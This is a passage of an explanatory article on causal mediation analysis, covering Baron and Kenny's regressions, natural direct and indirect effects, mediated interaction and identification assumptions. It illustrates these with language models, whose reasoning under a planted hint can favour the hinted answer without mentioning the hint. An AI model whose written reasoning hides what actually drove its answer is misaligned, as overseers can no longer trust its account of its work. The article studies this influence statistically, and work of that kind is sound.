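# Causal mediation analysis and its identification assumptions, applied to the reasoning of language models

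## What does it mean for one thing to affect another through a third?

Mediation analysis is a family of statistical methods for estimating how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through a particular intermediate variable. For example, a nutrition course may improve people's heart health by changing what they eat, and a researcher may want to know how much of the improvement came through diet and how much came in other ways. Psychologists, epidemiologists and political scientists have studied such questions for decades. More recently, researchers have asked them about language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, which often write out reasoning before they answer. The question is then how much of the input's effect on the answer passes through that written reasoning.

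*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives a medical example. A drug gives some patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which may affect the disease itself or strengthen or weaken the drug's effect. A health authority that expects patients to keep using aspirin as they do now needs only the drug's overall effect. A doctor deciding whether to discourage aspirin needs to know the drug's effect with and without it. A manufacturer that has found a way to eliminate the headaches wants to know how well the drug will work once it no longer leads patients to take aspirin.

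A language model's written reasoning can carry an effect in the same way. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding a hint that favoured a wrong option, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without, and kept 40 questions on which the hint made the hinted answer at least ten percentage points more likely. For each, they took reasoning that had led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and placed it after the same question with the hint removed. The model then chose the hinted answer more often, so some of the hint's influence had passed through the reasoning text.

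### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It starts from the prompt, the text that a user or experimenter supplies, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one and adds it to the end of the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text.

The software usually draws the next token at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The model gives each candidate token a score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If two candidates have scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one is drawn 73 percent of the time at temperature 1, 81 percent at 0.7 (the setting in *Thought Branches*), and almost always at temperatures close to zero. Small early differences can matter a good deal later.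 *ThoughtProbe* (2025) treats a line of reasoning as a sequence of steps, each with a probability that depends on the question and all earlier steps, so a different token at one step can lead to a different branch. We can therefore learn little from one run, which is why Macar and colleagues used a hundred.

Reasoning models generate their reasoning text (chain of thought) in this way, and then generate the answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) write the process as two draws, first of the reasoning given the prompt, and then of the answer given both the prompt and the reasoning. Since both draws depend on the prompt, a hint in the prompt can affect the answer directly as well as through the reasoning.

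### Treatments, mediators and the things people mistake for them

The treatment, X, is the cause under study, such as the drug or the hint. It equals 1 when present and 0 when absent. The outcome, Y, is the result of interest, such as recovery or the answer. A mediator, M, is anything that X affects and that in turn affects Y, such as aspirin or the reasoning text. A causal graph draws these as points joined by arrows, where each arrow represents a possible direct influence. Both examples have arrows from X to M, from M to Y, and from X directly to Y. Zaman and Srivastava draw this same graph for a hint, a chain of thought and a prediction. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than including one, because it asserts that no direct influence exists.

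A mediator has to come after the treatment and before the outcome, but otherwise the choice depends on the theory a researcher wants to test. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) gives the example of parents who have a child vaccinated against H1N1 flu. A virologist would look at antibodies as the mediator, while a social scientist might look at the consent form, because parents who have read about the risks may skip the second dose, which leaves the child more likely to catch flu.

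Other variables can look like mediators without being any such thing. Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024), in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, go through the usual suspects:

- A confounder is a common cause. Age makes both Alzheimer's disease and death more likely, so the two would go together to some extent even if Alzheimer's killed nobody.
- A collider is a common effect. Childhood wealth and school grades both influence how far a person's education has gone by age 25. Study only graduates and the relation between wealth and grades comes out distorted, because graduates from poor families will tend to be the ones who had good grades.
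- A moderator changes the size of an effect. If a blood-pressure medicine works better in women than in men, sex is a moderator.

Schuler and colleagues stress that researchers generally cannot tell from data which of these roles a variable plays. Researchers have to decide beforehand, using their knowledge of the subject.

Statisticians define an effect using potential outcomes. For a given patient, Y(1) is the outcome with the drug, Y(0) is the outcome without it, and the drug's effect on that patient is the difference. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient, but a randomised trial can estimate the average effect. Because the drug is assigned at random, the two groups differ only by chance in age, severity and everything else, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the drug's average effect.

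A mediator adds a second argument to the potential outcome Y. M(1) is the amount of aspirin the patient would take if given the drug, and M(0) is the amount without it. Y(1, 0) is the outcome with the drug and no aspirin. The total effect is then the average of Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), with aspirin left to follow the drug as it naturally does. The coin toss randomised only the drug, so patients still chose how much aspirin to take. Sicker patients may well take more of it and also recover less often, which would make severity a confounder of mediator and outcome even in a properly randomised trial.

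Schuler and colleagues usefully separate three steps. The first is to define the quantity, which requires potential outcomes but no data. The second is to identify it, which means showing that, under stated assumptions, it could be computed from the distribution of observable variables if we had unlimited observations. The third is to estimate it from the available data, such as a few hundred patients. A larger sample helps with estimation but cannot make up for the lack of a definition. The older approach to mediation analysis largely failed to separate these steps.

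### The method of Baron and Kenny

For many researchers, mediation analysis long meant the recipe that Baron and Kenny (1986), in *The Moderator-Mediator Variable Distinction in Social Psychological Research*, set out for psychologists. Schuler and colleagues put its citations at nearly 125,000. It consists of three regressions, that is, equations that predict one variable from others by the best-fitting straight line. In today's usual notation, with i for the constants and e for the errors, they are:

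M = i₁ + aX + e₁

Y = i₂ + cX + e₂

Y = i₃ + c′X + bM + e₃

Here a is the effect of the treatment on the mediator, and c is its total effect on the outcome. In the third equation, b is the mediator's effect with the treatment held constant, and c′ is what remains of the treatment's effect once the mediator is included. Baron and Kenny's criteria for mediation were that a, b and c all differ from zero in the predicted direction and that c′ be smaller than c. They called the mediation "perfect" if c′ was zero.

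The indirect effect can be computed in two ways. Multiply a by b: the treatment moves the mediator by a, and each unit of mediator moves the outcome by b. Or subtract c′ from c: take the whole effect and remove the part that does not go through the mediator. In a linear model these agree, and Imai and colleagues show why by putting the first equation into the third:

Y = (i₃ + b·i₁) + (c′ + ab)X + (b·e₁ + e₃)

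The coefficient of X must be the total effect, so c = c′ + ab and ab = c − c′. These equalities are exact as long as all three regressions use data from the same people, which is why *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* limits them to linear models with no missing data.

The same algebra shows that mediation doesn't require a nonzero total effect, as Baron and Kenny had held. If c′ and ab have opposite signs, they can cancel, leaving a total effect of zero even though the mediated effect is real. Pearl recounts an old example in which a contraceptive pill is suspected of causing blood clots but also prevents pregnancy, which itself makes clots more likely.

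Rijnhart, Valente and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Mediation Analysis for Models with a Binary Mediator*, report on 864 adolescents from eight schools, four of which were randomly chosen to receive lessons in resisting drugs. The mediator is whether a pupil, two months after the lessons ended, intended to smoke, and the outcome is whether the pupil smoked a month after that.

| | Intended to smoke | Of these, smoked | Did not intend to | Of these, smoked |
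|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons (493 pupils) | 54 | 30 | 439 | 43 |
| No lessons (371 pupils) | 63 | 40 | 308 | 43 |

Among pupils who had the lessons, 11.0 percent intended to smoke, compared with 17.0 percent among those without lessons, so a = −0.060. The shares who smoked were 14.8 and 22.4 percent, so c = −0.076. Pupils who intended to smoke were more likely to smoke than those who did not, by 46 percentage points in the group with lessons and 50 in the group without. The third regression combines these two differences into b = 0.477 and gives c′ = −0.047. Both ab and c − c′ equal −0.029. By this calculation, the lessons cut smoking by 7.6 percentage points, of which 2.9 came through weaker intentions to smoke and 4.7 through other routes.

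That split is credible only if certain assumptions hold. Baron and Kenny named two: that the mediator is measured without error, and that the outcome does not cause the mediator. If the coefficients are positive, measurement error in the mediator makes b too small and c′ too large, so a real mediator can be missed. Neither assumption rules out a common cause of the mediator and the outcome. For example, a pupil whose friends all smoke is more likely both to intend to smoke and to be handed a cigarette, so the friends' influence may account for some of that 0.477.

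### Where the product and the difference part company

Researchers usually prefer logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes such as smoking. It models the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Rijnhart and colleagues applied it to the same pupils and found that the lessons multiplied the odds of smoking by 0.603 in total, and by 0.682 with intention held constant. Subtracting one logarithm from the other gives an indirect effect that multiplies the odds by about 0.88. The product of coefficients gives 0.294 if the coefficient *a* also comes from a logistic regression, and 0.865 if it comes from a linear one. The estimated reduction in the odds of smoking through intention is therefore about 12, 71 or 13.5 percent for the same pupils, depending on the method.

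The figure of 0.294 comes from a mismatch of units. The coefficient b describes a change from no intention (0) to intention (1), while a logistic a is measured in log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit, so multiplying them makes little sense.

The difference method can report an indirect effect through a variable that the treatment doesn't affect. Suppose half the people in each group have M = 1, regardless of treatment. Among people with M = 0, the treatment raises the chance of the outcome from 10 to 50 percent; among people with M = 1, it raises the chance from 50 to 90 percent. The odds go up ninefold in both. Averaged over M, the chance rises from 30 to 70 percent, and the odds go up only 5.4-fold. Adding M to the equation therefore changes the treatment's coefficient, and the difference method counts that change as an indirect effect. Statisticians call this property of odds ratios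 non-collapsibility. The product method at least gets this case right, since a is zero, and Rijnhart and colleagues prefer it for that reason.

Even in a linear model, the treatment and mediator may interact, so that the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Adding a term hXM to the third regression allows for this. The direct effect is then c′ + hm, which changes with the level m at which the mediator is held. Imai and colleagues show that the indirect effect also has two values, ab with the treatment held at 0 and a(b + h) with the treatment held at 1. For the pupils, the two differ only slightly, at 3.0 and 2.8 percentage points.

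Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect does not always give the indirect effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a drug that works only with aspirin. If we hold aspirin at zero, the drug does nothing, so subtraction makes the whole benefit indirect. If we hold aspirin at a full dose, the drug produces the whole benefit directly, so subtraction makes none of it indirect. Neither answer is better justified than the other. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* concludes more generally that when treatment and mediator interact, the result of such a subtraction has no meaningful causal interpretation.

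The direct effect can be measured by holding the aspirin fixed and changing the drug. Pearl points out that the indirect effect can't be isolated in a similar way, because holding the drug fixed removes its direct action but also stops the aspirin from responding to it, which leaves nothing to measure. In a linear model without interaction, this problem is easy to miss because subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives the correct indirect effect. In other models, combining regression coefficients does not define the indirect effect, and *The causal mediation formula* (2012) finds that the results are distorted even when every coefficient is known precisely.

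Language models are far from linear models without interactions. The probability of an answer is a nonlinear function of the model's scores, and a hint may well affect the answer more after hesitant reasoning than after confident reasoning, which would be an interaction. The coefficient b is also hard to apply, because it is the effect of one more unit of the mediator, and a page of reasoning does not come in units. The potential outcome Y(x, m) avoids this problem because it is the answer that follows when the prompt is x and the reasoning text is m. An indirect effect can therefore be defined by exchanging one text for another, as natural effects are in modern mediation analysis.

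## What are natural direct and indirect effects?

Suppose that quitting smoking makes heart attacks less likely, partly by keeping blood pressure down. How much of the benefit would remain if quitting had no effect on blood pressure? *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) studies the general problem of separating an exposure's direct effects from its indirect effects, which occur through an intermediate variable.

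*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014) explains the "pure direct effect" with an imaginary trial of smokers who have normal blood pressure. Everyone in a randomly chosen group quits, and everyone else keeps smoking. The researchers record who has developed high blood pressure after one year and who has had a heart attack after two. The pure direct effect compares whether a person would have a heart attack if they kept smoking with whether they would have one if they quit but their blood pressure somehow stayed as it would have been had they kept smoking. Its average, divided by the average total effect, is the fraction of the effect that does not pass through blood pressure.

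Robins and Greenland paired this with a "total indirect effect", the further change in the outcome when the blood pressure of someone who quits responds to quitting as it normally would. They also showed that adjusting for the intermediate variable, the usual way to estimate a direct effect, can give a biased estimate. Randomising the exposure does not separate the two effects without special assumptions, even in a crossover trial, where each participant spends time both with and without the exposure.

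Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, recalls that researchers then neglected these effects for nine years because they thought the effects could not be determined from data. In 2001, Pearl kept the definition of the pure direct effect but renamed it the "natural" direct effect, worked out conditions under which it can be determined from data, and extended the idea to any chosen set of paths through a causal graph.

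### The definitions

All of these effects compare values of Y(x, m), the outcome when the treatment is x and the mediator is m.

| Effect | Average of | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect, CDE(m) | Y(1, m) − Y(0, m) | The treatment changes, and everyone has the same mediator value m |
| Natural direct effect (NDE) | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | The treatment changes, and each person keeps the mediator value they would have without it |
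| Pure natural indirect effect (pure NIE) | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | The mediator changes as it would under treatment, but the treatment stays absent |
| Total natural indirect effect (total NIE) | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) | The mediator changes in the same way, and the treatment stays present |

The term Y(1, M(0)) is unusual because it combines the outcome under treatment with the mediator value that would have arisen without treatment, and no patient can be treated and untreated at once. Naimi (2014) lists such "cross-world" combinations among the reasons natural effects are hard to interpret.

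A direct effect is what the treatment does while the mediator stays the same, but definitions differ on what "the same" means. The controlled direct effect sets the mediator to one value, m, for everyone, so there is a separate effect for each m. The natural direct effect keeps each person's mediator at the value it would have without treatment, and the average over people is a single number. Richardson and Rotnitzky describe another approach, which Robins proposed in 1986, that studies only the people whose mediator would be the same with or without the treatment. This fails if the treatment changes everyone's mediator, which can easily happen when the mediator is a continuous quantity such as blood pressure. It would be even less useful when the mediator is a page of reasoning, because a model rarely writes the same page word for word twice.

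The natural and controlled direct effects can differ. If a drug works only with aspirin, and a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, the controlled direct effect at a full dose of aspirin is the drug's whole benefit. The natural direct effect is zero, because this patient's M(0) is no aspirin. Pearl notes that working out the natural effect requires knowing how much aspirin the patient takes when untreated. We don't need to know this for the controlled effect, because we prescribe the dose.

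The manufacturer whose drug no longer causes headaches needs the natural effect, because its patients will take the aspirin they would take without the drug. That might be none for one person and a tablet a day for another, so no single dose m describes all patients. The change also doesn't eliminate all headaches, since people get them for reasons unrelated to the drug.

### Discrimination in hiring

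Pearl also drew an example of the natural direct effect from employment law. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), a US appeals court held that the central question in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, sex or religion "and everything else had been the same". Let X be an applicant's sex (0 for men, 1 for women), M their qualifications, and Y whether they get the job. The natural direct effect is how much men's hiring rate would change if employers treated men's applications as though they came from women, while the men's qualifications stayed the same. The pure indirect effect is how much it would change if men had the qualifications that women have, and employers still treated them as men.

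Natural direct and indirect effects help in choosing between policies. If the law prevents employers from learning an applicant's sex, any remaining gap in hiring between men and women must come through qualifications, so the indirect effect predicts its size. Pearl imagines a policymaker comparing this reform with one that removes inequality in education. Each reform disables a different path from sex to hiring. Neither sets everyone's qualifications to a fixed level, so a controlled direct effect would not help the policymaker choose.

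Similarly, a firm that hides a decision from a competitor gets the decision's direct effect without the effect of the competitor's reaction. If the firm instead convinces the competitor that the decision is real but secretly tells its own staff to ignore it, the firm gets only the indirect effect, through the competitor's reaction.

### Why there is no controlled indirect effect

We can isolate a direct effect by fixing the mediator, but fixing the treatment leaves no indirect effect to measure. There is also no variable on the arrow from X to Y that we could fix to block it.

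An indirect effect has to depend on how much the treatment changes the mediator, from M(0) to M(1), so Pearl defines indirect effects only in the natural form. Suppose we instead held the treatment at 0 and changed the mediator ourselves, say from no aspirin to a full dose. The result, Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0), would be the effect of aspirin on recovery. It would be just as large if the drug never gave anyone a headache, so it cannot be an effect of the drug.

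### An example with a hint

Suppose that X is a hint in the prompt of a language model. M is 1 if the model's reasoning favours the hinted option and 0 if it doesn't, and Y is 1 if the model gives the hinted answer. In this invented example, the reasoning favours the hinted option in 20 percent of runs without the hint and 80 percent of runs with it. The model then gives the hinted answer at these rates:

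| | Reasoning does not favour the option (m = 0) | Reasoning favours it (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No hint (x = 0) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hint (x = 1) | 0.2 | 0.9 |

To find the average outcome for any combination of prompt and reasoning, take the row for the prompt and weight its two entries by how often each kind of reasoning occurs:

Y(0, M(0)): 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14

Y(1, M(1)): 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.76

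Y(1, M(0)): 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34

Y(0, M(1)): 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.26

The figures 0.14 and 0.76 describe ordinary runs without and with the hint. The other two are for mixtures. For 0.34, the hint is in the prompt when the model answers, but the reasoning is of the kind that it writes without the hint. For 0.26, it is the other way round. Calculating the mixtures like this is legitimate only under certain assumptions, which the next section covers. If they hold, the effects are:

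Total effect = 0.76 − 0.14 = 0.62

NDE = 0.34 − 0.14 = 0.20

Pure NIE = 0.26 − 0.14 = 0.12

Total NIE = 0.76 − 0.34 = 0.42

The controlled direct effect is 0.10 when the reasoning does not favour the hinted option and 0.60 when it does. The natural direct effect is the average of these two values, weighted by how often each kind of reasoning occurs without the hint: 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.20. It is fairly small because reasoning written without the hint usually does not favour the hinted option, and in those cases the hint has little direct effect.

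Both indirect effects come from the same 60-point rise in favourable reasoning. Without the hint in the prompt, favourable reasoning raises the rate of hinted answers by 0.2, so the indirect effect is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. With the hint, it raises the rate by 0.7, so the indirect effect is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

Macar and colleagues measured something close to the pure indirect effect when they placed reasoning from hinted runs after a prompt without the hint. Their measure differs from it because they used only a selection of that reasoning, while M(1) includes all the reasoning that the hint produces, whether or not it leads to the hinted answer.

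### The effect that needs both

The natural direct effect and the pure indirect effect add up to 0.32, which is 0.30 less than the total effect. Compared with a run that has neither hint nor favourable reasoning, the hint alone adds 0.1 to the rate of hinted answers and favourable reasoning alone adds 0.2. Together they add 0.8, which exceeds the sum of their separate contributions by an interaction of 0.5. Since the hint makes favourable reasoning 60 percentage points more common, this interaction accounts for the remaining 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of the total effect.

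Statisticians call this part the mediated interaction. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, give the example of acid reflux, which inflames the gullet and can lead to cancer through that inflammation. In their simplified account, the inflammation heals once the reflux stops. This is mediated interaction because the inflammation leads to cancer only while the reflux continues. They contrast this with a high dose of radiation, which can permanently damage the gonads and leave a person infertile long after the exposure ends. That is pure mediation, because the damage has its effect whether or not the radiation is still present.

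Clownfish illustrate an effect that consists entirely of mediated interaction. All clownfish are born male, and one adult in each group turns into a female. The treatment is the group of males, the mediator is the female that comes from it, and the outcome is offspring. There is no direct effect because males produce no offspring without a female, and no pure indirect effect because a female produces none without a male.

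The aspirin patient is another such case, provided that aspirin alone does nothing for the disease. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives a further example, taken from a book by Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates certain proteins and then attacks the disease jointly with them. Neither the drug nor the proteins affect the disease alone, so the natural direct effect and the pure indirect effect are both zero, even though the drug works.

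Ikram and VanderWeele use a division of the total effect into four parts, which for the hint are:

| Part | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect at m = 0 | 0.2 − 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Reference interaction | 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Mediated interaction | 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Pure indirect effect | 0.2 × 0.6 | 0.12 |

The reference interaction comes from the 20 percent of runs in which the reasoning would favour the hinted option even without the hint. It involves no mediation, because the hint did not produce that reasoning. The reference interaction and the controlled direct effect add up to the natural direct effect of 0.20, and the mediated interaction and the pure indirect effect add up to the total indirect effect of 0.42.

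### Two ways to divide the total

To divide the total effect into just two parts, we have to assign the mediated interaction to one of them. There are two ways to do it:

Total effect = NDE + total NIE = 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62

Total effect = total NDE + pure NIE = 0.50 + 0.12 = 0.62

The total natural direct effect, a term used in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, is the average of Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)). The treatment changes while the mediator stays at its treated value, so the effect is 0.76 − 0.26 = 0.50. Imai and colleagues state that, in general, the total effect is the indirect effect under one treatment condition plus the direct effect under the other.

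Each sum splits the increase from 0.14 to 0.76 into two steps. We can first add the hint to the prompt, which gives 0.34, and then change the reasoning, or we can first change the reasoning, which gives 0.26, and then add the hint. In either order, the second step includes the mediated interaction, because only then are the hint and the reasoning it produces both in place.

Pearl gets the division into 0.20 and 0.42 by considering the change in reverse. The hint stays present, and only the reasoning goes back to what it would be without the hint. This changes the rate of hinted answers by 0.34 − 0.76 = −0.42. By Pearl's theorem, the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus this reverse indirect effect: 0.20 − (−0.42) = 0.62. In a linear model without interaction, reversing the change only reverses the sign of the indirect effect, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the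 total effect.

Which effect is "pure" and which is "total" therefore depends on which version of the prompt we label 0. If a hint is either present or absent, the obvious choice is the prompt without it. But there is no obvious baseline when comparing a hint towards option B with a hint towards option C, and swapping the labels turns the pure indirect effect into the total indirect effect with its sign reversed.

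### What share of the effect passes through the mediator?

Dividing the pure indirect effect by the total effect gives a "share mediated" of 19 percent (0.12/0.62), while using the total indirect effect gives 68 percent (0.42/0.62). Researchers could therefore report that reasoning accounts for either about a fifth or about two thirds of the hint's influence, with no error in the arithmetic.

Pearl finds a similar gap in an invented example about a school programme that raises the share of students passing an exam by 46 percentage points, partly by getting them to do more homework. The indirect effect is either 7 or 30 percent of the total. Pearl interprets the 7 percent as the part of the improvement "explained by" the extra homework, which the homework would produce without the programme, and the 30 percent as the part "owed to" it, which would disappear if the programme no longer led students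 to do more homework.

For the hint, the choice depends on what someone wants to change or find out:

- If the model wrote its reasoning without seeing the hint, but saw the hint when it answered, hinted answers would fall from 76 to 34 percent. The total indirect effect is the size of this fall, 42 points.
- If the model saw the hint while reasoning, and we removed it before the model answered, hinted answers would fall from 76 to 26 percent. The total direct effect is the size of this fall, 50 points. The rate would still be 12 points higher than if there had never been a hint, and those 12 points are the pure indirect effect.
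- If we forced the reasoning never to favour the hinted option, the hint's effect would shrink from 62 points to 10, the controlled direct effect at m = 0. The 52 points that disappear are more than either indirect effect, because they include the reference interaction as well.

Published results are easy to misread because researchers use the same names for different versions of these effects. Pearl uses "natural indirect effect" for the pure version. Others define it as the total effect minus the natural direct effect, which makes it the total indirect effect. Pearl objects that this definition makes the indirect effect redundant, and that it no longer describes a change from no treatment to treatment, as the direct effect does. The *mediate* command in the statistical software Stata lists "nie" and "pnie" as separate results, and "pnie" is the pure version. *Causal mediation analysis*,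 a 2025 review, divides the total effect into a natural direct and a natural indirect effect, so one of the two has to be the total version if there is any mediated interaction.

Sometimes no version gives a sensible share. Walking to work exercises the heart but also exposes the walker to polluted air. If the exercise lowered the risk of heart disease by 5 percentage points and the pollution raised it by 4, with no interaction, walking would lower the risk by 1 point in total, and the share mediated by pollution would be minus 400 percent. The two effects are much easier to understand in percentage points.

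## When can these effects be learned from data?

In the hint example, we calculated the 34 percent rate for a mixture of prompt and reasoning by combining runs with the hint and runs without it. This calculation is correct only if the two groups of runs are comparable in certain ways. Researchers who study people face the same problem and have worked out which assumptions are sufficient.

### A randomised experiment on news coverage

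Imai and colleagues illustrate these assumptions with a political psychology experiment that Nelson, Clawson and Oxley published in 1997. In it, 136 students watched a local newscast that ended with a story about a Ku Klux Klan rally in central Ohio. The researchers randomly assigned 67 students to a version that presented the rally as a matter of free speech, and the other 69 to one that presented it as a disruption of public order that might turn violent. The students then rated how much they would tolerate the Klan's speeches and rallies, and how important they thought public order was.

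On average, students who saw the public-order story rated public order 0.67 points higher and were 0.54 points less tolerant of the Klan. The researchers hypothesized that the story reduced tolerance by making students care more about public order. Imai and colleagues used a linear model without interaction and estimated that this route lowered tolerance by 0.51 points, nearly the whole effect. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.97.

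It also depends on the students' attitudes, which the researchers could only observe, although they randomised the newscasts. Political ideology may affect both the mediator and the outcome, because conservatives tend to care more about public order and are sometimes more sympathetic to groups like the Klan. If two students watched the same newscast and one came away more concerned about public order, they may already have differed in ideology.

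Even the order of events is an assumption here, because the students answered all the questions after the newscast. Imai and colleagues point out that another psychologist might expect opinions about the rally to change general attitudes, rather than the reverse. Schuler and colleagues cite a review in which more than half of the mediation studies had the same problem, because they measured the mediator and the outcome at the same time.

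### Sequential ignorability

Imai and colleagues prove that data can reveal natural effects under an assumption called sequential ignorability. Let C stand for characteristics that the researchers have recorded and that the treatment does not affect, such as age. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "among people with". The assumption has two parts:

Treatment ignorability: {Y(x′, m), M(x)} ⊥ X | C = c

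Mediator ignorability: Y(x′, m) ⊥ M(x) | X = x, C = c

Both must hold for every m and c, whether x and x′ are 0 or 1. Imai and colleagues also require positivity, which means that every treatment and every mediator value has some chance of occurring:

P(X = x | C = c) > 0 and P(M(x) = m | X = x, C = c) > 0

Treatment ignorability requires that, among students with the same recorded characteristics, knowing which story a student saw does not help us predict how concerned either story would make that student, or how tolerant the student would be at a given level of concern.

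Mediator ignorability concerns students who have the same recorded characteristics and saw the same story. It requires that those who became more concerned about public order were not more or less inclined to tolerate the Klan for reasons other than that concern, which may well have changed their tolerance. Within each group, levels of concern must be distributed as if a second lottery had assigned them.

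Since x and x′ can differ, mediator ignorability also covers outcomes under the story a student did not see. For example, knowing that a student became very concerned after the public-order story must not help us predict how tolerant that student would have been after the free-speech story, with concern fixed at any given level. No experiment can check this, because it links a student's reaction to one story with the same student's outcome under the other.

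Randomising the treatment ensures treatment ignorability, even if C is empty. A coin toss is unrelated to ideology, so conservatives are equally likely to see either story. But among people who see the same story, conservatives may still end up more concerned about public order than liberals, so mediator ignorability can fail even in a perfectly conducted randomised experiment.

The researchers could record ideology before the newscast and include it in C, but they would still have to assume that there is no other common cause, such as a student's experience of crime. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) describes this half of the assumption as "particularly strong", and it can be false without any sign in the data. Imai and colleagues prove that, without mediator ignorability, data from a randomised experiment are compatible in the linear model with a mediated effect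 of any size in either direction. They therefore recommend a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how far the assumption would have to be violated to overturn a result.

### Consistency

Sequential ignorability is about potential outcomes. To connect these with observed data, we must also assume consistency, which means that if a person receives treatment x and has mediator value m, the outcome we observe is Y(x, m).

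This assumption can fail, though it may seem true by definition. Imai and colleagues remark that anyone who writes Y(x, m) already assumes that the outcome depends only on the values of the treatment and the mediator, not on how they came about. Aspirin probably meets this requirement, because a tablet should work the same way whether a patient takes it for a headache or on a doctor's orders. It is less clear that concern about public order does. One student might rate its importance at 6 because of a newscast, and another because an experimenter had asked for an essay about riots. The two might have different things in mind and react differently to the Klan. The same doubt arises when an experimenter gives a language model reasoning text that the model did not write.

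Consistency can also fail when people affect one another. Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis*, give vaccination as the typical example, since my risk of infection depends partly on whether you are vaccinated. *Mediation Analysis With Intermediate Confounding* treats "no interference" between people as a separate assumption and extends it to the mediator. In the study of lessons against smoking, for example, one pupil's intention to smoke must not affect whether another pupil smokes, which is implausible for teenagers in the same school.

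Schuler and colleagues add that consistency is plausible only if researchers measure the variables without error. They consider a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.80, which researchers often regard as acceptable. In linear models, using it to measure the mediator would make the estimated natural indirect effect about 20 percent too small.

### Positivity

Positivity ensures that the people we need for a comparison exist. Suppose every patient on a drug takes aspirin and nobody else does. Then we can't observe how the drug works without aspirin, and a larger study of the same kind would not help.

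Imai and colleagues require every mediator value to be possible under both treatments, but Nguyen and colleagues show that a weaker condition can be enough for some effects. Suppose patients on the drug sometimes take aspirin, while patients off the drug never do. To learn the average of Y(1, M(0)), we need patients who took the drug without aspirin, and we have some. To learn the average of Y(0, M(1)), we also need patients who took aspirin without the drug, and we have none. We could estimate the natural direct effect and the total indirect effect, but not the total direct effect or the pure indirect effect.

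Researchers can check positivity, unlike the ignorability assumptions, by looking for combinations of characteristics, treatment and mediator value that never occur in their data.

### Four kinds of confounding

Epidemiologists usually list four conditions instead of two. The table applies them to the newscast experiment, and its last column shows which ones are needed to identify the controlled direct effect, according to Schuler and colleagues.

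| Condition, after adjusting for C | What would violate it | Does randomising the treatment secure it? | Does the controlled direct effect need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unmeasured confounder of treatment and mediator | Students worried about public order choose the public-order story | Yes | No |
| No unmeasured confounder of treatment and outcome | Students hostile to the Klan choose the public-order story | Yes | Yes |
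| No unmeasured confounder of mediator and outcome | Ideology affects both concern and tolerance | No | Yes |
| No confounder of mediator and outcome that the treatment affects, measured or not | The public-order story frightens students, and fear affects both concern and tolerance | No | No |

Yimer, Lunt and colleagues (2023), in *BayesGmed*, write the same four conditions in symbols, in the order of the table:

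M(x) ⊥ X | C

Y(x, m) ⊥ X | C

Y(x, m) ⊥ M | X, C

Y(x, m) ⊥ M(x′) | C

The last line is cross-world independence. Statisticians dispute whether anyone can justify it, because one person may be unable to receive treatments x and x′ together.

The two lists largely agree. Treatment ignorability rules out any confounding of the treatment with the mediator or the outcome that remains after adjusting for C. Mediator ignorability does the same for confounding of the mediator with the outcome. It also rules out confounders that the treatment affects, because it must hold after adjusting for C alone, and C contains nothing that the treatment affects. Imai and colleagues show that their assumption implies cross-world independence.

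The term "sequential ignorability" refers to different assumptions in different works. *Sampling weighting strategies in causal mediation analysis* uses it for all four conditions together. Older work by Robins uses it for a weaker assumption, which allows researchers to adjust for variables that the treatment has affected. This weaker assumption is not enough to identify natural effects.

Yimer and colleagues apply the conditions to a trial of cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone for chronic widespread pain. After six months, 26 of the 112 patients who had the therapy felt much better or very much better, compared with 7 of the 109 who had usual treatment. Random assignment makes that comparison trustworthy. The researchers then examined four possible mediators one at a time: fear of movement, active coping, passive coping and sleep problems. None of the mediated effects was statistically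 significant. Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret, because each mediator could confound the analysis of another. For example, if therapy makes patients less afraid to move, and moving more improves both their sleep and their health, then fear of movement is a treatment-affected confounder in the analysis of sleep.

### Why it is not enough to measure the confounder

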